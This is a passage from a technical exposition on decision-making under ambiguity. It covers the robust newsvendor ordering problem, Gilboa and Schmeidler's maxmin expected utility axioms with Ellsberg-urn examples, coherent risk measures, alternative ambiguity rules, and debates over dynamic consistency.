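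q = μ + (σ/2)·√(hp/c).

This is the best order when c/p is below 1 − h. When c/p is above 1 − h, the same argument applied to leftover stock gives an order below the mean, μ − (σ/2)·√((1 − h)p/(p − c)). Both formulas need adjusting for very cheap or very expensive goods, where the condition that demand cannot be negative affects the result.

If h is ½ in the example, the order is about 124 and the guaranteed profit rises from 680 to 705. The difference is largest when demand is strongly skewed. In the first section's case where demand is 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 otherwise, h is 0.9. The order then drops to about 95 and guarantees a profit of 715, while a seller who knew the distribution could earn 720.

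If h is 0.8, knowing it does not raise the guarantee above 680, because Scarf's worst distribution has exactly this share. The recommended order also jumps at 0.8, from 130 just below it to 92.5 just above. A small error in estimating h can therefore switch the recommendation from one order to the other, although the two guarantee almost the same profit near 0.8. Few other kinds of shape information lead to formulas this simple. Das and colleagues note that using symmetry or a single peak usually requires numerical optimisation.

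Merzifonluoğlu and Geunes restrict the set more directly, to mixtures of common continuous distributions. For each order they take the largest expected shortage among the components. No mixture can exceed it, because a mixture's expected shortage is an average of its components' expected shortages. At an order of 122.5 the expected shortage is 3.9 for normal demand and 4.2 for uniform demand, but 7.5 for Scarf's two-point distribution. A seller who was sure demand was a mixture of the normal and the uniform could count on a profit of 713 instead of 680. But the guarantee fails if demand has a heavier tail than any distribution on the list.

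### Sellers who dislike risk

All of these sellers are risk-neutral, but a seller with little cash may also worry about bad days. A common measure of this concern is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which here means the average profit over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. Natarajan and colleagues found the corresponding order in 2011 for a known mean and standard deviation, and Li and colleagues recover it as a special case of their own result. The order follows Scarf's rule, with the critical ratio multiplied by the chosen share. In the example, a seller who looks at the worst three quarters of outcomes orders 106, one who looks at the worst half orders 94, and one who looks only at the worst tenth orders nothing.

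CVaR can also be used with sets of distributions built around estimated probabilities. In its newsvendor example, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) compares the order that is best under the estimated probabilities with the order that has the best worst-case result over nearby probabilities. The difference between their worst-case results shrinks as the sample grows.

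Under CVaR, more risk aversion always means a smaller order. Han and colleagues found in 2014 that the opposite can happen when a seller maximises average profit minus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the product's cost is high relative to its selling price, a more risk-averse seller of this kind orders more. Li and colleagues attribute this puzzling result to the standard deviation, which counts unusually good days as risk along with the bad ones. A seller who penalises it heavily enough can reject an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

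Li and colleagues replace it with measures that do not have this flaw, and derive the best order for all of them. One of these measures subtracts a multiple of the average distance between profit and its median. With a multiple of 0.2 and a unit cost of 2, the order rises from 122.5 to about 124.5, because leftover stock costs little and the seller is guarding against lost sales. With a unit cost of 7, it falls from about 87 to 83. In the standard model with a known distribution, greater risk aversion always reduces the order. Li and colleagues also show that a seller with several products can work out each order separately, however the demands depend on one another.

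## Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility

Scarf assumed that the seller ranks orders by their lowest expected profit. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later worked out which patterns of choice are equivalent to ranking options this way. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), they stated six axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. A prior is a belief in the form of a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if they held a set of priors and ranked every option by its lowest expected utility over that set. The *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published the final version in 1989.

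### Two urns that no single prior explains

Gilboa and Schmeidler open with an example from Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the chooser knows nothing about the proportions in urn B. One ball is drawn from each urn, and the chooser ranks four bets, each of which pays $100 if a particular colour is drawn from a particular urn. People usually do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

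Suppose such a person had a single prior that gave black from urn B probability p. Preferring black from urn A to black from urn B means that p is below ½. Preferring red from urn A to red from urn B means that 1 − p is below ½, so p is above ½. No value of p satisfies both. Changing the utility of money does not remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that no probabilities can account for such choices. A rule that ranks bets only by their worst outcome cannot account for them either, since each of the four bets might pay nothing. Ellsberg still thought the choices were reasonable. Several leading theorists kept to them after seeing that they conflicted with Savage's axioms, and so did Savage when Ellsberg showed him the examples in 1958.

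In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the chooser knows too little about urn B to form a single prior, so they consider several and value each bet at its lowest expected utility. Suppose the priors give black from urn B a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and, for simplicity, that utility equals dollars. A bet on urn A is then worth $50. A bet on black from urn B has an expected value between $40 and $60, so it is worth $40. A bet on red is also worth $40, because its expected value is lowest when black has probability 0.6. As in Scarf's problem, the worst distribution depends on the choice.

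### States, acts and mixtures

The axioms use a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. It contains states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and lotteries with known probabilities. An act assigns a lottery to each state. In a bet on urn B, the states are "black" and "red", and betting on black is the act that gives $100 for certain in the black state and nothing in the red state.

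A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. A bet on urn A counts as constant because it offers an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn from urn B. In the newsvendor problem, the states are levels of demand and each order quantity is an act. An order of 122.5 gives a profit of 605 if demand is 85 and 980 if demand is 160.

For acts f and g and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives, in each state, f's lottery with probability α and g's lottery otherwise. An even mixture of the two bets on urn B is like tossing a coin after the draw and holding the bet on black if it lands heads and the bet on red if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, the chance of winning $100 is one half, so this mixture is the same act as a bet on urn A.

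The notation f ≿ g means that the person likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means that the person strictly prefers f, and f ~ g means that the person is indifferent between them. These are the six axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent. | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h |
| Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act does not change which is better. | For constant h and 0 < α < 1: f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h |
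| Continuity | No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. | If f ≻ g ≻ h, some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 give αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. | If f(s) ≿ g(s) for every state s, then f ≿ g |
| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. | If f ~ g and 0 < α < 1, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f |
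| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent among all acts. | f ≻ g for some f and g |

Most of these axioms are common in theories of choice, but monotonicity implicitly assumes that the person values a prize equally in every state. If illness is one of the states, it excludes someone who would value $100 more highly when ill than when healthy.

### Why hedging matters

The usual independence axiom is stronger than certainty-independence, because it allows h to be any act. Anscombe and Aumann used the stronger axiom to derive a single prior, so the usual urn choices, which no single prior can explain, must violate it.

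Let f be the bet on black from urn B and g the bet on red from the same urn. The person is indifferent between them, so the usual independence axiom requires indifference between ½f + ½g and ½g + ½g. The first mixture is equivalent to a bet on urn A and the second is g, so the person would have to be indifferent between the urns.

Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the usual axiom ignores hedging. Each bet alone is worth 40, but an even mixture of the bets on black and red has an expected value of 50 whatever urn B contains. Mixing with a constant act provides no such hedge. An even mixture of the black bet with a sure 50 gives 75 on black and 25 on red, so its lowest expected value is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 45, halfway between 40 and 50. They add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, so they are less likely to change their minds.

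Hedging also explains Ellsberg's better-known example, in which one urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them, so the preference should not switch.

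But the prize on yellow affects the two bets differently. It hedges the bet on black, which now wins on exactly 60 balls. The bet on red no longer has a known probability of winning, because it now depends on the unknown number of yellow balls. If the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls, the lowest expected values are 33 for red, 22 for black, 67 for "black or yellow" and 56 for "red or yellow", which reproduces the usual choices.

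Uncertainty aversion requires that a person not dislike hedging. Ellsberg found a minority who deliberately preferred urn B, whose contents are unknown, and he considered them just as reasonable. They violate the axiom because a bet on urn A is a mixture of the two bets on urn B, and they like it less than either.

### The theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler first consider acts that give finitely many different lotteries. A preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of priors such that

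f ≿ g exactly when min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

Here the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The priors need only be finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many disjoint events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

The preference determines u except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. It also determines C if non-degeneracy holds. Without it, the person is indifferent among all acts, so u is constant and every set of priors fits equally well.

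C is unique only if it is required to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Someone who considers only the priors 0.4 and 0.6 for black ranks all acts the same way as someone who considers every prior from 0.4 to 0.6, since the lowest expected utility always occurs at 0.4 or 0.6. The theorem represents both people by the full range.

A seller who follows Scarf's rule fits this description, with profit as utility and C as the set of distributions with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. But the axioms do not require that set. A seller who considered only normal distributions with means from 80 to 120 would also satisfy them.

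Ellsberg's proposal for explaining the urn choices is also a special case. It values a bet at a weighted average of its expected utility under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected utility over all the distributions the person thinks possible. Since expected utility is linear in the probabilities, this equals the lowest expected utility over a smaller set, found by moving every distribution part of the way towards the estimate. If the estimate for black is 0.5 with a weight of 0.8, and any composition of urn B is possible, the probability of black in the smaller set runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Ellsberg's formula then values the bet on black at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40, as before.

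### How the proof works

Checking that ranking acts by their minimum expected utility over the priors in C satisfies the axioms is easy, but constructing u and C from the preference alone is harder.

A mixture of constant acts is itself constant, so among these acts certainty-independence is the full independence axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on choices between lotteries then gives the utility function u.

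Every act can now be given a number. Monotonicity implies that an act is no better than getting its best lottery for certain and no worse than getting its worst lottery for certain. By continuity, some mixture of those two constant acts is as good as the act, and the act's number is the utility of that mixture. Monotonicity also implies that two acts with the same utility in every state get the same number. The number therefore depends only on the list a of utilities, one for each state, and is written I(a). For the bet on black from urn B, a is (100, 0) and I(a) is 40.

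The axioms give I four properties:

- Raising the utility in any state never lowers I.
- Scaling a list scales its number: I(λa) = λI(a) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Adding the same amount t in every state adds t: I(a + t) = I(a) + t.
- I is superadditive: I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

Scaling follows from certainty-independence. Take an act and an equally good constant act, and mix both, in the same proportions, with a constant act of utility zero. The mixtures are still equally good, and their utilities have shrunk by the same factor. Mixing with a constant act of another utility gives the rule for adding t.

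Superadditivity follows from uncertainty aversion, with one extra step because that axiom applies only to equally good acts. The list (100, 0) has the number 40, and (10, 30) has 18. Adding 22 to the second list in both states gives (32, 52), which also has 40. Uncertainty aversion now applies, so the even mixture of (100, 0) and (32, 52), which is (66, 26), has a number of at least 40. Subtracting 11 in both states gives (55, 15), the even mixture of the original lists, with a number of at least 29, the average of 40 and 18.

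The last step derives the priors geometrically. For a list b with a positive number, it uses two sets. The upper set contains every list whose number is above 1. The lower set contains every list that is no higher than the constant list 1 in any state, every list that is no higher than the rescaled list b/I(b) in any state, and all mixtures of these. No list in the lower set has a number above 1, so the two sets do not overlap. Both sets are convex, which for the upper set depends on superadditivity. By a standard theorem, a flat boundary, or hyperplane, therefore separates them.

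For urn B each list is a point in the plane, with the utility on black as x and on red as y, and the boundary is a straight line. Take the bet on black. Dividing (100, 0) by 40 gives (2.5, 0), and the line through this point and (1, 1) is

0.4x + 0.6y = 1.

The coefficients are a prior, with probability 0.4 for black and 0.6 for red. The bet on red gives the line 0.6x + 0.4y = 1, so its prior is 0.6 for black and 0.4 for red. The coefficients always add to 1, because the line passes through (1, 1). They cannot be negative, because a list that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in one state belongs to the lower set.

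Every list in the upper set lies on the far side of the line, so under this prior the expected utility of any act is at least its number, and the expected utility of b equals its number. Repeating this for every b gives a collection of priors, and each act's number is its lowest expected utility over them. C consists of these priors and all their weighted averages and limits. For urn B, C is the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

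Uniqueness follows by a similar argument. If two different closed, convex sets represented the same preference, one would contain a prior missing from the other, and a hyperplane separating that prior from the other set would give an act that has different values under the two sets. This act would then be equivalent to a different constant act under each set, since a constant act has the same value under every prior. That contradicts the assumption that both sets represent the same preference.

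Gilboa and Schmeidler then show that the preference extends in exactly one way to bounded acts with infinitely many values. The newsvendor problem needs this extension because demand may take any value. The extension applies because the profit from an order q in the running example always lies between −2q and 8q.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also define independence between two sources of ambiguity. Suppose we draw independently from two urns like B, each with priors from 0.4 to 0.6. The set for both draws contains every product of a prior for one urn and a prior for the other, plus the weighted averages of these products. A bet that both balls are black is worth 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16. A bet that the colours match is worth 48, because the probability of a match is lowest when the prior is 0.4 for one urn and 0.6 for the other, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Whether the colours match is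 thus much less ambiguous than the colour of either ball.

### Wald, Schmeidler and probabilities that do not add up

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret C in two ways. It can be a set of beliefs, which extends Savage's theory from one prior to several. It can also be the set of distributions that may be true in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms lead to Wald's minimax criterion. By this they mean minimising the largest expected loss, and they explicitly set aside Savage's alternative of minimising the largest regret.

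Gilboa and Schmeidler cite earlier work that used several priors. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed an interval of priors in 1961 and tried to derive it from the odds people would accept. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen studied tests between two sets of distributions in 1973, using an integral devised by the mathematician Gustave Choquet.

The theory closest to the maxmin theorem, which Schmeidler had been developing since the early 1980s, also relies on Choquet's integral. Schmeidler (1989), *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, replaces the prior with a capacity. A capacity gives each event a number from 0 to 1, and a larger event never gets a smaller number, but the numbers for separate events need not add up. For urn B it could give 0.4 to black and 0.4 to red. The value of an act is its worst outcome plus, for each step up to a better outcome, the size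 of the step times the capacity of the event in which the person gets at least that outcome. The bet on black is then worth 0 + 100 × 0.4 = 40, the same as under the maxmin rule. In 1987 Gilboa obtained the same representation without lotteries, by weakening the sure-thing principle.

The two theories agree whenever the capacity ν is convex, meaning that

ν(E or F) + ν(E and F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F)

for all events E and F. The Choquet value is then the lowest expected utility over the core, which is the set of priors that give every event at least its capacity. For urn B the core is again the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

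Maxmin and Choquet expected utility can disagree when the capacity assigns each event its lowest probability over a set of priors. Suppose two coins are each fair, but nobody knows whether they always match, always differ, or do something in between. An act pays $50 for heads on one coin and another $50 for heads on the other. Its expected value is $50 under every prior, so its maxmin value is $50.

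The lowest probability of at least one head is ½, when the coins always match, and the lowest probability of two heads is zero, when they always differ. The Choquet value is therefore 50 × ½ + 50 × 0 = 25, although no single prior gives both of these probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler also note that C can be smaller than the core even when the capacity is convex.

Schmeidler requires independence whenever the acts are comonotonic, which means there is no pair of states where one act gives a better outcome in the first state and another gives a better outcome in the second. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so it is comonotonic with every act. Schmeidler's axiom therefore implies certainty-independence, but the converse is false. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the maxmin model as more tractable and arguably more intuitive than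 Schmeidler's.

### The theorem without lotteries

Anscombe and Aumann's lotteries have given probabilities. In Savage's framework, an act gives a prize for each state, and all probabilities must be derived from the person's choices. In *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (2000), Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren proved a version of the theorem for Savage's acts. This was difficult because certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion both refer to mixtures, and Savage's framework has no lotteries with which to form them.

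They solved it by finding prizes that are evenly spaced in utility. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the prize and, as before, the priors for black from urn B range from 0.4 to 0.6. For any bet that pays no more on black than on red, the worst prior gives black a probability of 0.6, so the person values all these bets as if that probability were known.

This person is indifferent between a sure $36 and a bet that pays $16 on black and $81 on red, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. They are also indifferent between a bet that pays $36 on black and $81 on red and a bet that pays $16 on black and $144 on red. In both comparisons the same loss on black, from $36 to $16, offsets the gain on red, so the steps from $36 to $81 and from $81 to $144 are equal in utility. An observer who does not know that the person's utility is the square root of the payoff can still conclude from these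 choices that $81 is halfway in utility between $36 and $144, and can use it in place of an even mixture of the two.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues use such sequences as rulers to restate the two axioms in terms of prizes alone. Seven axioms are then equivalent to the maxmin rule, again with a unique C. Prizes must fill an interval of numbers, but two states are enough, whereas Savage's theory requires infinitely many. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) sets out another method, due to Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues. This method uses preferences to find the prize halfway between two others, repeats the step to find quarter points, and uses continuity to reach any proportion.

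### The same result for financial risk

Regulators and banks reached nearly the same mathematics by asking how much capital a risky position requires. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe a position's risk as the amount of money that must be added to make it acceptable. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for such a measure ρ and called measures with all four coherent. If I = −ρ, these properties match those in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof.

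| Property of a coherent risk measure | Matching property of I = −ρ | Axiom that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A position that pays at least as much in every state is no riskier | I never falls when payoffs rise | Monotonicity |
| Adding cash t lowers the risk by t | I(X + t) = I(X) + t | Certainty-independence |
| Doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for other multiples | I(λX) = λI(X) | Certainty-independence |
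| ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | I(X + Y) ≥ I(X) + I(Y) | Uncertainty aversion, with certainty-independence |

So a coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss:

ρ(X) = max over P in C of E_P[−X].

A bookmaker who owes $100 if a red ball comes out of urn B needs $60 of capital, since the highest probability of red is 0.6. One who owes $100 on black also needs $60. But a bookmaker who owes both will pay exactly $100, and so needs $100 instead of $120. Combining the positions reduces the capital needed for the same reason that mixing the two bets raised their value. The average over a chosen worst share of outcomes, which the previous section used for cautious sellers, is also coherent. When that share is half, C contains every distribution that at most doubles the probability of any event.

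Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, treat −ρ as a risk-adjusted value, which is how Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker ranks acts. The representation is older, and *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) finds a version for finitely many states in Huber's 1981 work. Kuhn and colleagues trace the term "distributional robustness" to Huber in the same year, and they call maxmin expected utility a theoretical underpinning of DRO.

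Gilboa and Schmeidler derive utility from preferences and apply the scaling property to utility, so a person may still care less about each extra dollar. Coherence takes money as given and applies scaling to it, so a loss ten times as large needs exactly ten times the capital, even if that loss would bankrupt the firm.

Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi (2023), in *Decision-making under risk*, bring the approaches together by stating Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for payoffs in money, with a slightly stronger form of monotonicity. Maximising the resulting utility is the same as minimising a coherent risk measure. The axioms leave the set of priors open, so they add another axiom, that a person finds a position at least as good as nothing exactly when its expected value is non-negative under every distribution in a given set. That set must then be the set of priors. For example, a newsvendor who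 accepts exactly those gambles on demand that do not lose money on average under any distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 has in effect chosen Scarf's set.

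## What the set of priors means, and objections to the maxmin rule

Scarf's seller and Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker both rank options by their lowest expected value over a set of distributions, but the sets have different origins. The seller knows the mean and standard deviation of demand and considers every distribution that fits them. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person's choices and find the one closed, convex set that reproduces them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) points out that a set found in this way need not match any probabilities the person has learned from outside.

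Suppose a person learns only that an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black. That information allows any probability of black from 0 to 1. If the person values a $100 bet on either colour at $40, and utility equals dollars, then under the maxmin rule their priors for black range from 0.4 to 0.6. A DRO user who guarded against every probability the information allows would value both bets at zero.

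### From information to priors

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, put the information into the theory. Their decision maker compares pairs, each made up of an act f and a set A of distributions that contains the true one. The person can therefore compare a bet on black from an urn with 50 balls of each colour with the same bet on an urn of unknown contents. Gilboa and Schmeidler's main axioms, applied to every A, imply that the person values f given A at

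min over P in φ(A) of E_P[u(f)],

where φ is a personal rule that turns information into a set of priors.

The axioms so far allow φ(A) to include distributions outside A. Two more axioms ensure that φ(A) is always a subset of A. If A contains a single distribution, the person must value acts by their expected utility under it. If f is at least as good as g under each distribution in A, the person must also find f at least as good as g given A. A more cautious person has a larger φ(A).

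Further conditions lead to a simple form,

φ(A) = (1 − ε)s(A) + εA.

Here s(A) is the Steiner point of A, a central member that is the midpoint when A is a range of probabilities. Every distribution in A moves towards s(A), and ε, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the original spread that remains. For the urn of unknown contents, ε = 0.2 gives the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Ellsberg's formula in the previous section has the same form, except that there the person supplies the central estimate.

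The choice of ε can greatly change the order. Suppose demand is either 70 or 130, and the seller knows only that the probability of 130 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With a price of 10 and a unit cost of 2, stocking more than 70 is profitable on average only if this probability exceeds 0.2. A seller with ε = 1 plans for a probability of 0.1 and orders 70, while one with ε = 0.5 plans for 0.3 and orders 130.

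Gajdos and colleagues also find that a person who cares only about which chances of winning are possible must use the whole of A, as DRO does. Such a person values a bet on black equally in a two-colour urn and a three-colour urn with unknown proportions, because in both the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. For the same reason, they value a bet on red in the three-colour urn as much as a bet that wins on either black or red.

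Let a be the lowest probability of black in the person's set for the three-colour urn. The lowest probabilities of red and of "black or red" are then also a. But black and red each have probability at least a, so "black or red" has probability at least 2a, and a must be zero. Extending the argument shows that the set contains every distribution. A seller who describes each order only by the profit distributions it might produce, and who accepts the other axioms, therefore has a reason to guard against all of A.

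### Completing a ranking that evidence leaves incomplete

Gilboa and colleagues derive the maxmin rule from two rankings instead of one. A preference is "objectively rational" if the person who holds it can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively rational" if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. Their axioms for the objective ranking imply a unanimity rule, similar to one that Truman Bewley had proposed: f ranks at least as high as g only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in a set C.

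Unanimity leaves many pairs of options unranked. In the running example, if demand is 70 or 130 with equal probability, an order of 90 has an expected profit of 620 and an order of 122.5 has an expected profit of 717.5. If demand is 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 otherwise, the expected profits are 720 and 687.5. Both distributions have the stated mean and standard deviation, so the evidence does not show which order is better. The seller still has to choose an order, and needs a complete ranking to do so.

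Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the complete ranking to respect every objective preference. "Default to certainty" requires the person to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the evidence shows that the act is at least as good. If the complete ranking meets both conditions and is also transitive and continuous, it must follow the maxmin rule over the same set C.

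The order of 122.5 shows why. It earns at least 680 under every distribution in Scarf's set and exactly 680 under one. If the seller considered it exactly as good as a sure profit of 690, that would contradict default to certainty, which makes the sure 690 strictly better because the order earns less than 690 under one of the distributions. If the seller considered it equal to a sure 670, that would contradict consistency. The order earns more than 675 under every distribution, so consistency makes it at least as good as a sure 675, which is better than 670. The same arguments rule out every value other than 680.

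Here the priors represent the evidence, but default to certainty is a strong condition. The seller would have to accept a sure 681 in place of the order, although the order earns about 716 if demand is normal. Gilboa and colleagues call even a slightly weaker version of the condition much more demanding than consistency. Without default to certainty, the person's set can be any closed, convex subset of the priors that the evidence allows, which agrees with Gajdos and colleagues' result.

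### What the axioms justify in optimisation

The 1989 theorem shows that a seller can guard against the worst distribution in a set and still have complete, transitive preferences that respect dominance. It does not provide a way to choose the set.

Scarf's guarantee of 680 follows from the mean and standard deviation of demand, whatever the seller's preferences are, so it does not depend on the theorem either. Conversely, someone can satisfy every axiom with a set that excludes the true distribution, and then the worst case over that set guarantees nothing. The theorem also applies only if the same set is used for every option. It does not cover a seller who minimises regret, or one whose set changes with the order quantity.

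### Alternatives to using only the worst prior

Under the maxmin rule, a bet whose chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is worth the same as one whose chance lies between 0.4 and 0.9. This is less extreme than it sounds when the set of priors is inferred from a person's choices, because the set is then only wide enough to reflect that person's caution. The objection is stronger in optimisation, where the set comes from data. Economists have proposed several rules that depend on more than the lowest expected utility.

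This table gives their formulas and applies each to a $100 bet on black from an urn of unknown contents, with utility equal to dollars. Here p is the probability of black.

| Rule | Value of an act f | Assumptions for the urn | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] | p from 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 |
| Alpha-maxmin | α·max over P in C of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α)·min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] | p from 0.4 to 0.6, α = 0.25 | 45 |
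| Smooth ambiguity | the sum over i of π_i·v(E_i[u(f)]) | p is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal weight, v(x) = −e^(−x/10) | 45.7 |
| Variational | min over all P of E_P[u(f)] + c(P) | c(P) = 500(p − 0.5)² | 45 |
| Multiplier | min over all P of E_P[u(f)] + θR(P, P₀) | p = 0.5 under P₀, θ = 500 | 47.5 |

Alpha-maxmin is Hurwicz's weighted average of the worst and best cases. In Scarf's problem, the best case for any order of at least 100 is demand that almost always equals its mean. Equal weights on the best and worst cases therefore reduce the order from 122.5 to about 106, and a weight of 0.6 or more on the best case reduces it to exactly 100.

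Gajdos and colleagues note the difficulty that no fixed α makes alpha-maxmin reproduce ordinary expected utility. A person who treats all colours in an unknown urn as equally likely values a bet on one colour at one half when there are two colours and at one third when there are three. When the information allows every possible mixture, alpha-maxmin gives these values only if α is ½ in the first case and ⅓ in the second.

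The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every prior. The person gives each prior P_i a weight π_i, calculates the expected utility E_i under it, applies an increasing, concave function v to each E_i, and takes the weighted average. In the example, the average is 45.7 after converting back to dollars. A more sharply curved v brings the value closer to 40, and a linear v gives 50. But the model requires weights, and a seller who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand has no obvious way to weight the infinitely many distributions that fit them.

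Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed variational preferences in 2006. These replace the fixed set with a penalty c(P) that is zero for the most plausible distributions and higher for others. In the example, the sum of the expected value and the penalty is smallest at p = 0.4, where the expected value is 40 and the penalty is 5. The maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it.

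Multiplier preferences, from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on robust control in economics, are another special case. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy R, a measure of how far P departs from a reference distribution P₀. A high θ means the person trusts P₀. In the example, the minimum is at about p = 0.45, where the expected value is 45 and the penalty adds about 2.5. Both rules minimise over distributions, so they keep the convexity that alpha-maxmin generally loses.

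### Choices that reverse as information arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object to all of these rules because they doubt that avoiding ambiguity is rational at all. The paper was published the next year in *Economics and Philosophy* as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. It uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, which counts a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed. Ellsberg's choices did well on this test in single bets, since several leading theorists kept to them on reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these choices fail the test when people learn something between one decision and the next.

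The urn from the previous section holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, of which between 20 and 40 are black. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is yellow, and reveals its colour later. Before the announcement, a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow is worth about $67 under the maxmin rule, and a bet that pays $100 if it is red or yellow is worth about $56.

If the ball is yellow, both bets pay. If it is not, the person updates each prior by Bayes's rule. The probability of red is then 30/50 with 20 black balls and 30/70 with 40. The bet that pays on red is worth 43, because its lowest probability is 30/70. The bet that pays on black is worth only 40, because its lowest probability is 20/50. The person preferred "black or yellow" before the announcement, but finds "red or yellow" at least as good after either announcement. The preference changes because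 learning that the ball is not yellow removes the hedge that the prize on yellow gave the bet on black.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein examine several ways of dealing with such a reversal, and their examples, applied to this urn, show that each leads to trouble.

The person might not foresee the reversal. Suppose the "red or yellow" bet is free, while a fee of 1 buys the right to choose between red and black after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The person pays the fee, planning to choose black, and then switches to red. They end up with the "red or yellow" bet minus 1, which is worse in every state than the free bet.

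A person who foresees the switch knows that waiting for the announcement leads to a bet worth 56, whereas committing to black immediately gives a bet worth 67. They would pay up to 11 to avoid getting the information before choosing.

Or the person might keep to the original plan. Suppose that yellow pays nothing unless the person pays a fee in advance. With a fee of 30, paying and planning to choose black is worth 67 − 30 = 37, more than the 33 from choosing red without paying. With a fee of 40, it is better not to pay and to choose red. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the person therefore chooses black if the fee was 30 and red if it was 40. At that point the two cases differ only in money already spent, so the person is letting a sunk cost affect the choice, which economics students are taught not to do.

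The fee affects the later choice only by determining whether yellow would have paid. Someone who keeps to the plan does so because it hedged against a state that did not occur, and the dispute is whether that is still a good reason. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it is not, because beliefs should change only in response to facts. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit that is sensible in real life, where an opponent may control the odds, but misapplied in an experiment, where nobody does.

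Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing models fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational, but argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. In Nehring's view, robust choices depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Another reply in the same debate held that Ellsberg's examples are too narrow a test of whether reasonable people would want to act this way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Bewley with exposing a real weakness in the Bayesian approach, which is that it does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

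A seller who uses Scarf's rule for a single order can accept much of the criticism, because the reason to order 122.5 is the guarantee of 680, which holds whether or not the seller dislikes unknown odds. Reversals become a practical problem for a seller who orders repeatedly.

### Rectangular sets

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002, final version 2003), Epstein and Schneider showed when the maxmin rule avoids reversals. They require dynamic consistency: if one act is at least as good as another after every possible piece of news, it must be at least as good beforehand. If a person satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage, their choices are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is rectangular and they update each prior by Bayes's rule.

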